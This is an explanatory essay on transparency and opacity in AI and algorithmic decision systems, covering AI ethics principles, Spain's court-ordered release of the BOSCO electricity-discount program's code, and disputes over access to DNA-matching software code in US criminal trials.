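# Transparency in AI ethics: explaining opaque systems and opening the organisations that use them

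## What transparency asks of AI, and three reasons why systems are opaque

Transparency is one of the most common principles in AI ethics, the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. It means that information about an AI system and its use is available in a form that a given audience can use for a given purpose. People should be able to understand how a system reaches its results, and the organisations that build or use the system should disclose what they do with it. The lack of such information is called opacity, and a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden is called a black box.

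When a bank refuses someone a loan because of a computed credit score, the applicant wants to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the result, so that they can correct a mistake or apply again later. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the data behind the score and the approval rates for different groups of applicants, and has little use for the reasons behind one refusal. If the case reaches court, the judge needs a record of which figures went into the decision, what came out, whether an employee looked at it and whether the bank followed its own rules. The public needs to know that the bank uses such a score, who supplied it and how often it is wrong.

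*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) includes this dependence on the asker in its definition of transparency, which is always of something, for an audience and for a purpose. Something is transparent when relevant information exists, the audience can get it, and they can understand it well enough for their purpose. Each condition can fail separately. The first fails if a bank kept no record of its decision. The second fails if a supplier refuses to release the record, or puts the crucial fact in a footnote that no search turns up. The third can fail if an answer is technically complete but only an expert could use it, not the applicant. The paper also separates transparency from openness, which is an attitude of an organisation. An open organisation may still not be transparent if it publishes thousands of pages that nobody can sort,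 and a secretive organisation can become transparent through a leak.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) shows how far the questions diverge in practice, using a municipality's hiring process. The plan was to add an AI tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. The paper gives examples of the questions that each role has good reason to ask. A candidate asks at what step they were eliminated and what would have changed the result. The HR manager asks whether recruiters applied the criteria consistently, which takes records of many cases, while someone hearing an appeal needs a log of a single case. Some of the answers did not exist. Human evaluators score a minority of the candidates in place of the software, and the list that goes to the employer does not show which ones. The municipality's recruiters and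 hiring manager chose the shortlist in a meeting without formally recording their grounds, which no explanation of the AI model could supply.

### The demand in international principles

Both demands appear in the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Under Principle 1.3, developers (the organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (those that use them on or for other people) should foster a general understanding of what the systems can and cannot do, and tell people when they are dealing with one, including at work. They should also give those affected plain information on the data, factors or logic behind a result, and give anyone the result harms enough information to challenge it. A revision in May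 2024 clarified what information these organisations should provide.

These duties all depend on context and the state of the art. The duty to explain a result applies only "where feasible and useful", but the duty to make a challenge possible has no such condition. A bank that argued its model was too complex to explain would still have to give the applicant something they could use to contest a refusal. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary on the text, adds that transparency does not in general extend to source code (the human-readable instructions of a program) or proprietary datasets. These may be trade secrets (commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it secret), and they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

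The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, made transparency one of seven requirements in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The requirement, which PANELFIT's *Transparency* reproduces, applies to "the data, the system and the business models", so it covers more of the organisation than the OECD text does. When nobody can explain a system, other measures may be necessary, according to a summary of the guidelines, *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019): records that let someone trace a result, access for auditors, and plain communication about what the system can do. How much an organisation should do depends on the setting and on how badly a wrong result would hurt someone.

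By then most documents of this kind called for transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness came next with 68. The count overstates the agreement, because the researchers grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under one heading, and the documents differed widely on what organisations should reveal. Some called for disclosure of the source code, others for disclosure of the system's limitations or the name of whoever is responsible for it. Proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, and proposals for audits mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. A company that offers a technical explanation of its own model keeps more control over what outsiders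 learn than one that allows an audit.

### Secrecy, missing skills and complexity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the standard account of why systems are opaque, and most later work builds on it. Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, caused by deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the complexity of machine learning itself. People had often treated these as one problem, but each needs a different remedy.

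In *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses Google's PageRank, a method for ranking search results, as his example of secrecy. Google guards the details because rivals could copy them and because website owners who knew the exact rule could manipulate their position. A government that ranks citizens by likely tax fraud also has reason to fear manipulation. The legal remedy is to change the rules that protect the secret or, where publication would do real damage, to appoint auditors who examine the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines. Danaher thought this form of opacity should be the easiest to address, since people create it and can end it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes nearly the opposite view, that the problem of secrecy can be hard to solve and that a solution is not always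 desirable. The two views are compatible, because disclosure is technically possible but the owners of the secret have strong reasons to resist it, and their resistance is occasionally justified.

If the bank published its source code, most applicants could not read it. This opacity comes from a lack of technical skills, and nobody intends it. Danaher suggests teaching programming in schools and, following Burrell, training journalists to explain technical matters to the public. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) also suggests independent experts who advise the people affected. Expert advice looks the most practical option for a rejected applicant, just as a person with a lawsuit hires a lawyer instead of studying law. However, such experts are scarce. Aula and Erkkilä (2024) point out in *AI and transparency* that disclosure often lacks an audience with the knowledge and resources to scrutinise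 a decision and challenge it.

Complexity keeps a system opaque even when the code is public and the reader is an expert. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages by their headers and words, using rules it has derived from many earlier messages, and its makers may be unable to state those rules. Burrell traced the difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", a phrase quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025). The remedy has to be technical, either a simpler model or an added method that explains the complex model's results. New laws or better schooling will not remove the difficulty.

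One system can be opaque in all three ways. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes a model that its owner conceals as intellectual property and that would be incomprehensible even if released. Disclosing such a model may not bring the applicant any closer to a reason. The paper also recommends that organisations keep records and logs of the whole decision process, including human steps. This would help with the problem at the municipality, where the information was missing because nobody had written it down. That problem fits none of Burrell's forms very well.

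### Why reading the code does not give the reason

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. If a bank refuses everyone with more than two missed payments, that rule is in the source code, where a reader can find the reason for a refusal. In machine learning, the programmer writes a calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which the program sets from past cases. To train a credit model, the developer feeds in records of old loans whose outcome is known. The program makes a prediction with its current weights, compares it with what the borrower did, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, until the predictions stop improving. The trained model is the calculation with its final weights.

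The code for all this can be short, and it might look much the same if the records described tumours instead of loans. A reader can see from the code how the program adjusts its weights, but what the model learned from the bank's records is stored in the weights themselves.

A small model can be interpretable, meaning that its structure is simple enough for a person to follow how it computes each result. For example, a bank might lend to anyone who scores at least 30 points on a model that starts every applicant at 40, adds 10 for each thousand euros of monthly income and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. An applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month and has missed three payments gets 40 + 20 − 45 = 15 points, so the bank refuses the loan. With only two missed payments, the applicant would have scored 30 and received it.

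A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, chains many such sums together. It applies a nonlinear step to the results of each layer of sums, such as turning every negative value into zero, and then passes them to the next layer. Because of this step, a missed payment may lower one applicant's score a lot and another's hardly at all, depending on everything else in the file. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything that a loan officer would recognise as a reason. An inspector who has all the weights can recompute the applicant's score exactly and still be unable to say why it is low. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), this is true even of a system's creators when they have the code, the trained weights and the datasets. Unfair treatment usually arises from how the learning process interacts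 with the data, so a review of the code is very unlikely to reveal it, as Larsson and Heintz observe in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (2020).

For such models, researchers have developed post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes two main kinds. One fits a simple stand-in model to the complex model's behaviour, sometimes only around a single case. The other, feature attribution, divides a result among the inputs and shows how much each pushed it up or down. These methods can be very useful for finding faults. Image models have misclassified huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background, and a method that highlights the most influential parts of the picture can show a developer that the snow mattered more than the animal.

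In the points model above, the explanation is the calculation itself. A post hoc explanation is a second calculation about the first, and it can be wrong, so its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what produced the result) needs a separate check. Brännström and colleagues warn that an explanation can satisfy the person who receives it without being based on the real decision process.

The usual argument against using interpretable models everywhere is that they are less accurate. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* calls this trade-off well known, and the OECD accepts that requiring explainability may harm performance in some systems. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) disputes how much this matters in public decisions, arguing that the loss varies and may often be small, and that the organisation choosing the model may also benefit from opacity because it escapes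 scrutiny. Deployers can measure the loss for a given task, so those who say that only an opaque model will work should be able to show the comparison.

### Reasons for valuing transparency

Most arguments for transparency treat it as a means to something else. The simplest is that it helps people find errors. Amazon once tried out a tool for scoring job applications, and the tool favoured men because most of the past applications in its training data came from men. Nobody can correct a fault like that without seeing some of the data or the results. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines justify transparency mainly as a way to reduce harm and improve AI.

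Transparency also serves accountability. To hold an organisation responsible, people need to know what it did and how the system contributed. An applicant needs some of the same information for contestability, the ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it corrected. European law now supports this with a right to an explanation in some cases, and in criminal trials it is part of the defendant's right to a fair procedure. But information alone does not produce accountability. Aula and Erkkilä note that knowing about a harm may achieve little if no existing law covers it, and that selective disclosure can give people a false sense of security. They also distinguish accountability from trust, which many guidelines name as a goal. Trust promotes wider acceptance of AI, and an organisation can gain it without being trustworthy.

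Transparency also helps people make informed choices. Consumers who know how a product works can decide whether to use it, and an official who knows the limits of a risk score is less likely to let it replace their own judgement.

Respect for persons is another reason for transparency. Hayes and colleagues see transparency mainly as a means to other ends, but they add that people who make decisions about others must respect their agency, which entails telling them honestly what led to the outcome. On this view, the bank owes the applicant an explanation for its own sake, even if the refusal was correct and nothing the applicant learns will change it.

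The two kinds of reason can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an independent auditor inspects the bank's model in confidence and finds it accurate and fair. If transparency is only a means to good decisions, that may be enough. Hayes and colleagues partly agree. They hold that developers need not always build an explainable algorithm, as long as someone can demonstrate that it will cause no harm where it is used, and that disclosure to a reliable auditor can sometimes replace public disclosure. But if the bank owes the applicant an explanation out of respect, the audit is not enough, because the applicant still does not know why the bank refused.

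## Spain's electricity discount: the court order to release a benefits program's code

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, and since November 2017 a government program called BOSCO has checked who qualifies. It returns a yes or a no without giving reasons. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, spent seven years trying to obtain the program's source code, and in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release it. BOSCO applies fixed rules written by people and does not learn from data, so its opacity came from secrecy, one of the three causes Burrell identifies.

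### What BOSCO decides

The discount is currently 42.5%, or 57.5% for households that the regulations class as severely vulnerable, according to Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026). Most applicants qualify through a low income. The income limit depends on household size and can rise if, for example, a member has a disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners who receive only the minimum pension, qualify for the lower discount at any income.

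People apply for the discount through their electricity supplier. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, describes the procedure. An employee of the supplier enters the household's details in BOSCO, which compares them with government records, including tax and social security data. The screen then shows that the household meets the requirements, that it does not, or that the check was impossible. The supplier cannot see the underlying data and must follow the result, which no official reviews. Applicants who disagree can complain to the consumer authorities, but they do not know which requirement they supposedly failed. The government described BOSCO as a mere tool for checking requirements. Spain's data protection authority disagreed in November 2024 and classed BOSCO's results as automated decisions about individuals.

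BOSCO came into use when the government tightened the rules and made existing recipients reapply by the end of 2018. About 1.5 million were successful, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change. A retired widow who had applied on grounds of income was among those refused. By the FSFE's account, her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. She and several others contacted Civio.

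Faulty software was probably only part of the problem. In 2018 Civio had already warned that nearly two million households would miss out on the discount unless the government simplified the procedure and explained it properly. More than half of the households entitled to the discount still do not receive it, according to CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*, a September 2026 analysis on a Spanish blog. The number of these households that BOSCO wrongly refused is unknown.

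### The first documents and the errors in them

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that showed how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal, so Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the public body that reviews such cases. The ministry told the Council that a program was neither "content" nor a "document" and so was not public information. It also argued that releasing the program would endanger security and allow others to copy it. In February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument, for which the ministry had given hardly any reasons, but agreed that intellectual property protected the code. It ordered the ministry to release everything else.

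The ministry then handed over two documents, which Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes public. One, the functional analysis, sets out what the program does and how. The other lists types of applicant and how the program should respond to each. Using these documents, Civio found that BOSCO denied the discount to widows entitled to it and asked large families for consent that the regulations did not require. Civio reported the errors to the government.

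The rule for large families shows how easily such an error can arise. Before anyone can check a household's income, every member over 14 has to consent, and the supplier cannot process an application without these consents. A large family qualifies for the ordinary discount at any income, however, so there is nothing to check. The ministerial order accordingly exempts large families from this procedure unless they want the higher discount. A programmer might write the rule for the ordinary discount like this (the example is invented, since the real code is still secret):

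1. If the household is a large family, grant the discount.
2. If a member over 14 has not consented to the income check, reject the application.
3. If the household's income is within the limit, grant the discount. Otherwise refuse it.

The program works down the list and stops at the first line that decides the case. A couple with three children, the eldest of whom is 16 and has not signed the form, gets the discount under line 1. If the programmer had put line 2 first, the program would reject the same family for lack of a signature that the law does not require. Families in which everyone had signed would still get the right answer, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years. The family would see only the rejection, but someone who read the code alongside the ministerial order would see that the consent check came too early.

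The documents were enough to expose two errors, but Civio still had reason to want the code. A functional analysis describes the design, and a programmer can depart from that design by accident or change the program later without updating the document. Test cases catch this only if they include the right household. In the example, a tester who used only families with complete forms would find nothing wrong. Civio had also built an online tool with Spain's market regulator that told people whether they qualified. Such a tool can show what BOSCO's answer ought to be, but not why BOSCO gives a different one.

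### Two defeats in the lower courts

Civio sued for the code and lost in December 2021. The Central Administrative Court reasoned that the regulations determine who has a right to the discount, and that BOSCO is only a tool used in the process. It also reasoned that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it and prove that they met the requirements. A judge can correct a single refusal without looking at the code, but the applicant first has to suspect a mistake and decide that an electricity bill is worth a legal dispute. Even if they win, the program will repeat the mistake with other applicants.

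The court also accepted the government's evidence on security. An IT official had warned that attackers could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to its defenders. They might then reach applicants' personal data, including whether someone had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. The official's report also mentioned the use of ministry computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, stated that releasing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

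The National High Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024 on much the same grounds. The courts ordered Civio to pay 3,500 euros in costs for the two defeats, according to its article *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*. By then the Transparency Council had dropped its opposition to release. The government had also published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, and invited the public to help improve it.

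### How the Supreme Court weighed the interests

The Supreme Court reversed these decisions in judgment 1119/2025, dated 11 September 2025. Spanish law lets an authority withhold information that would harm interests such as intellectual property or public security. But the refusal must be justified and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether a stronger interest favours access. The judges found that the National High Court had established a risk of harm and treated it as sufficient, without weighing it against the interests in favour of access.

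In favour of access, the Tribunal Supremo noted that BOSCO automatically decides claims to a social right meant for vulnerable people, without giving reasons. Spanish public authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and the reasons for an automated decision are found in the parameters written into the code. There was also no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly. Civio's account of the ruling highlights the "multiplier effect" of a coding error, which can deny the discount to thousands of people, while an official's mistake on a form affects one applicant.

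Civio had argued that BOSCO had no copyright because it was in effect a regulation, and regulations have none in Spain. The court held instead that copyright protects BOSCO like other software. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, which matters little when the state has written a program to carry out a public duty and does not compete in a market. The court thought the ministry could easily reduce any remaining risk by setting conditions, such as forbidding Civio to redistribute the code or having it sign a confidentiality undertaking.

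Civio reads the ruling as applying to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. That seems too broad, because the court requires interests to be weighed anew in each case, and its copyright argument depended on the state owning the program. A company that sells its program to many governments has more to lose from disclosure, as in the disputes over whether defence experts may inspect commercial DNA-matching software.

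The judges had to accept the factual finding that disclosure creates security risks, because appeals of this kind cannot reopen the evidence. But they disagreed with the conclusion the lower courts had drawn from it. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, so if it were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code from a public body. The code contained no applicants' data. The court added that openness can improve security, because an authority that expects outsiders to read its code has reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers may find flaws early enough for someone to fix them. It cited Radar COVID as a case where the government had not considered the risks an obstacle to publication.

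This last argument is about as general as the one it answers, and the court described the benefit only as potential. The argument also fits badly with the suggested confidentiality conditions, because if Civio may read the code but not share it, hardly anyone else can look for flaws. The stronger point is that the government had not shown that releasing BOSCO posed a specific danger that outweighed the interest in checking it.

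### Whether the government has complied

At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. The Digital Freedom Fund, which finances legal action on digital rights, has since given it 25,000 euros to document how Spanish authorities resist the ruling. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio plans to send new requests to other public bodies, with priority for social security and employment services, and select two or three cases for litigation. Vink, writing in August 2026, does not report that Civio has received BOSCO's code. The 2019 documents revealed the errors known so far, and it remains unclear whether the code contains others.

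Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

### Gaming, attack and cost

One objection to publishing code is that people will game the system, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* defines as socially undesirable behaviour that gets someone a result they do not deserve. BOSCO offers little opportunity for this. Its rules are already public, and applicants cannot simply claim a low income because the program checks incomes against official records. Someone might exploit a bug that grants the discount by mistake, but disclosure would also help the ministry find that bug. The objection is more serious for programs that select people for fraud investigations, but Rotterdam and Amsterdam have given outsiders access even to such models.

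The same article proposes starting with information that nobody can use to game the system, such as how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them for some groups. If the disparity were large, the organisation would have to disclose more or justify keeping the rest secret. The Spanish ministry could have published the share of refusals that were wrong among pensioners, large families and other groups of applicants. A high figure for widows would have pointed to the fault without revealing any code.

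The danger of an attack is harder to dismiss, because BOSCO has access to very sensitive data. The danger depends partly on what the ministry releases. Civio argued that the code should not contain the credentials for the tax and social security databases. If it does, the ministry has a security problem whether or not it publishes anything. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. An attacker would probably learn little from a list of conditions and income limits, and Civio could still use this part to check the program against the regulations. The government maintained that its objections covered the whole application. Civio won access to the complete code, so the court did not need this compromise, but releasing only the decision-making part looks like a good option for systems where the security risk is greater.

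The government did not cite cost in its defence. Removing passwords from the code and preparing it for release should not take much work for a program of this kind. Civio bore a much larger expense, from seven years of litigation and the costs orders against it.

### Seeing the system or hearing about it

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada argue in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022) that the debate about AI has changed what people mean by transparency. It used to mean, as in freedom-of-information law, that the public could see the documents themselves, such as the minutes of a meeting or a dataset. Much of the discussion about AI is instead about explaining a system's results. The organisation that gives an explanation decides what to include, and outsiders cannot compare it with the original. Busuioc and her colleagues warn that once explanations pass for transparency, disclosure seems unnecessary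 and organisations can justify more secrecy. They criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act, which in their view did more to protect secrets than to open systems to the public.

The BOSCO case supports much of this argument. The government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that nobody needed the code to know the requirements, because they were all in the legislation. Their explanation was correct about what the program was supposed to do, but the program did something else, which Civio discovered only from internal documents. Most applicants could not have understood those documents, which is a common objection to disclosure. Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, lawyers and campaign groups can study disclosed material on the public's behalf and raise the alarm, much as Civio did for the widows.

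Still, disclosure would not have replaced an explanation for the widow. If the supplier had been able to tell her "your income is above the limit", she could have replied, without anyone reading the code, that the limit did not apply to her. Busuioc and colleagues say that disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. It seems best to require both disclosure and explanation, so that outsiders can use the disclosed material to check whether the explanations are true.

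### France and South Africa

France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 includes source code among the government documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances, but the FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access since then. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer went to court for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates, and lost.

In South Africa, the dispute was about the rules themselves. Since 2020 the country has paid a small monthly grant, now 370 rand (about 23 US dollars), to people without an income. Regulations from 2022 allowed applications only through an online form, and automated checks of bank accounts and government databases determined who qualified. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*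 (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. One check treated any bank deposit as a sign of income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. Access to the source code would have helped little here, because a program that applied the deposit test perfectly would still have excluded people with no income. The government appealed, and in late August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

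## DNA-matching software in criminal trials: who is able to check the code

Civio could find BOSCO's errors by comparing its documents with the law. The software that crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA can't be checked this way, because it calculates how strongly a sample points to a suspect, and nobody knows the correct figure. In two US disputes, over a New York City program and a commercial one called TrueAllele, defendants asked for the source code so that their own experts could look for faults. Few people have the skills to do this, so getting permission was only part of the problem.

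### How the software weighs a mixed sample

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of locations, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. A clean sample from one person shows at most two alleles per locus, and an analyst can often compare it with a suspect's DNA by eye. A swab from a gun that several people have touched may show five or six, with no sign of which came from the same person. If there is little DNA, an allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add an extra one (drop-in).

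Probabilistic genotyping programs use statistical models to interpret such samples. They compare two hypotheses: that the suspect contributed to the sample (Hp, the prosecution's), and that an unknown, unrelated person did so instead (Hd, the defence's). The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the laboratory's data. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution and a ratio below 1 supports the defence. The ratio is not the probability of guilt, and it cannot show when or how the DNA got there.

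In an invented example, a knife carries DNA from the victim and one other person. At one locus the victim has alleles 10 and 11, and the swab shows 10, 11 and 12. The suspect has 12 and 14, so if he is the other person, his 14 must have dropped out. If each of the other person's alleles has a 10% chance of dropping out, the victim's always appear, and there is no drop-in, the probability of this result under the prosecution's hypothesis is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

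For the defence's hypothesis, suppose out of 100 random people, 1 has two copies of allele 12, 4 have a 12 and one of the victim's alleles, and 14 have a 12 and some other allele. The remaining 81 have no 12 and could not have produced the result. In the first group, the 12 appears unless both copies drop out. In the second, only the 12 needs to appear, because the victim's DNA hides the other allele. In the third, the 12 must appear and the other allele must drop out. The probability is therefore 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.09 = 0.0585, and the likelihood ratio is 0.09 / 0.0585, or about 1.5, which slightly favours the prosecution.

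If the programmer had set the drop-out rate at 1%, the same calculation for the same swab and suspect would give 0.0099 / 0.051, or about 0.19, which favours the defence by five to one. Programs multiply the ratios from all the loci, so such differences can compound.

A likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, unlike a breathalyser reading, which police can check against a blood test. TrueAllele's developer ran five other programs on data from a gun in a Pennsylvania case, for which TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Their ratios ranged from 1.71 thousand to 17.2 trillion, according to Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. All five linked the defendant to the gun, but the highest ratio was ten billion times the lowest, so whether such a ratio links a defendant to the evidence deserves more trust than its size.

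### The undisclosed step in New York's program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. A state commission approved the program based on a validation study in which the office tested it on 439 DNA mixtures with known contributors. For years the office refused to let defence experts examine the code, even under a protective order, which would have limited who could see it and what they could do with it.

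Defence lawyers first tried to check FST without its code. With the help of college interns, they ran the validation data through another program, reQBT, according to an account published by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. The two programs gave the same answers in many cases but not in others. The team could not work out why, and began to worry that reQBT was at fault.

In July 2016 the federal judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant evidence and granted access to it under a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The defence hired Nathaniel Adams, a computer science student who worked for a forensic consultancy. His result differed from the one in the laboratory's validation study, according to Wright State University's *Wright State computer science student playing key role in DNA software debate*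 (2018).

The code contained a function that nobody outside the office knew about. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019), which Adams co-wrote, explains that at each locus the function added up how common the sample's alleles were in the population. If the total reached 97% in any of four reference populations, the program left the locus out of the calculation without telling the user. Totals above 100% should be impossible, but FST sometimes produced them, and the office removed the loci instead of fixing the cause. The office made this change in 2011, within about two months of putting FST into use, and did not report it to the commission. An official later stated that the change had not affected the program's methodology.

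Suppose three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.02. Together they give 20 × 10 × 0.02 = 4, which was "limited" support for the prosecution on the office's own scale. Without the third locus, the ratio is 200, or "strong" support. If a sample shows nearly every common allele at a locus, most people fit, so that locus provides little evidence about them. But if a suspect has a rare allele that is missing from the sample, that locus is good evidence of innocence, and FST could discard it.

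Matthews and colleagues measured the effect by running the program with the function switched on and off. It affected 104 of the office's own 439 validation mixtures. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. In five of these, the function changed the result from pointing away from an innocent person to pointing towards them, and about as many results changed the other way. The researchers found no sign that the office had meant to harm defendants. The function probably decided few cases, but before the review no defendant could find out whether it had decided theirs.

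Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. By then the city had stopped using FST (Route Fifty, *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence*, 2017).

### The order to open TrueAllele

In April 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Using conventional methods, analysts could not interpret the DNA on a revolver that officers found along Pickett's escape route. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, and the program identified Pickett as a source.

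At the time, criminal courts in New Jersey admitted a new scientific method only if it was generally accepted in its field. To contest whether TrueAllele met this standard, the defence asked for the software's source code, the outside components it relied on, design documents, bug reports and a history of changes. The defence also asked for the data from the validation studies, including any wrong results.

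Cybergenetics treats the code as a trade secret. It offered to let an expert read it on an isolated computer, under supervision and with only handwritten notes. The expert could not run the code and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The prosecution also demanded $3 million of liability insurance. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated in a statement opposing disclosure that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

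The trial judge refused to order access on the defence's terms, and Pickett appealed. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed the decision. It held that when prosecutors rely on new DNA-matching software, a defendant who shows a specific need for the code and development documents must get them, under a protective order. The judges based this on the rights to a fair trial and due process. Under the ruling, trial judges should consider how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, how to protect the company's property, and anything unusual about the case.

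The court left the exact terms to the trial judge but criticised the company's proposal, which included an automatic fine. Companies in patent disputes inspect each other's code under protective orders, and the judges knew of none that imposed such a fine. They also reasoned that if reading the code took more than eight years, as Perlin estimated, an inspection limited to reading could not be meaningful.

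The court's reasoning about STRmix, a competing program, is weaker. The opinion's introduction gives the impression that access to the program's code first revealed its errors, but the judges later concede that testing had already detected them. The company behind STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its product. The New York case supports the court's conclusion better.

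It is unclear what the order achieved for Pickett. The trial court issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and a request to appeal again followed three weeks later. Cybergenetics' list of rulings up to February 2026, *TrueAllele® Source Code*, has no later entry for the case.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered access to the code in early 2021, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). Defence experts examined it, but the defendant, Ellis, pleaded guilty. One of those experts later testified for Hunter Anderson, the defendant in the gun case on which the developer ran five other programs. The expert did not identify any specific fault from the earlier review, and Anderson's lawyers did not ask the court to relax the protective order so they could use the review's findings. Protective orders protect the company's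 secrets, but they can also prevent later defendants and the public from learning whether the code is sound.

### What each kind of check can catch

An expert can repeat the validation studies, run the program on new samples, or read the code. Repeating a study shows whether the published results can be reproduced and whether they still hold for the version now in use. The defence team did a variation of this with reQBT and found a discrepancy, but not its cause. A repeated study also misses whatever the original did not test. If the developer tested only mixtures of DNA from unrelated people, the repeat will not show how the program handles DNA from brothers.

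Testers can fill such gaps with new samples. A laboratory mixes DNA from known people, and the tester counts how often the program links someone to a mixture they did not contribute to, or misses someone who did. This can expose faulty biological assumptions as well as programming errors. But testing will miss a fault that arises only under rare conditions unless a sample meets those conditions. And because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check against, a tester may not notice that the program reports a million where a thousand would be more reasonable.

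Reading the code is the best way to find undisclosed steps, departures from the published method and values fixed in the code without explanation. It cannot show whether the published method is any good, since a program may correctly implement a poor model. It also cannot show how much a fault matters. In New York, the review found the function, but only later tests measured its effect. For this reason Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, asked to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it.

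### Whether validation studies are enough

Developers reply that testing makes code review unnecessary. According to a statement by Cybergenetics, Virginia's state laboratory has reported TrueAllele results in more than 800 criminal cases without having or needing the source code. Guidelines from a working group associated with the FBI also call for testing and not for code review.

The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania accepted this view in March 2026 in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, where Judge Bove (2026) wrote that what matters is whether outsiders can test the program. The defence had received TrueAllele's algorithm and a log of changes to its code, and could run the program on the gun data and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The defence declined to run any tests, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*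 (2024). The government presented 42 validation studies, one of which found a false-match rate of 0.005%. The company's expert estimated a rate of 2 to 6% for human analysts.

Anderson's side argued that programmers average about six errors per thousand lines, so TrueAllele would contain roughly a thousand. Bove considered this speculation because nobody had shown that any such error affected a result. The objection is reasonable in Anderson's case, where one of the experts had seen the code. For most defendants it is circular, because they would need to see the code to find an error that would justify giving them access to it.

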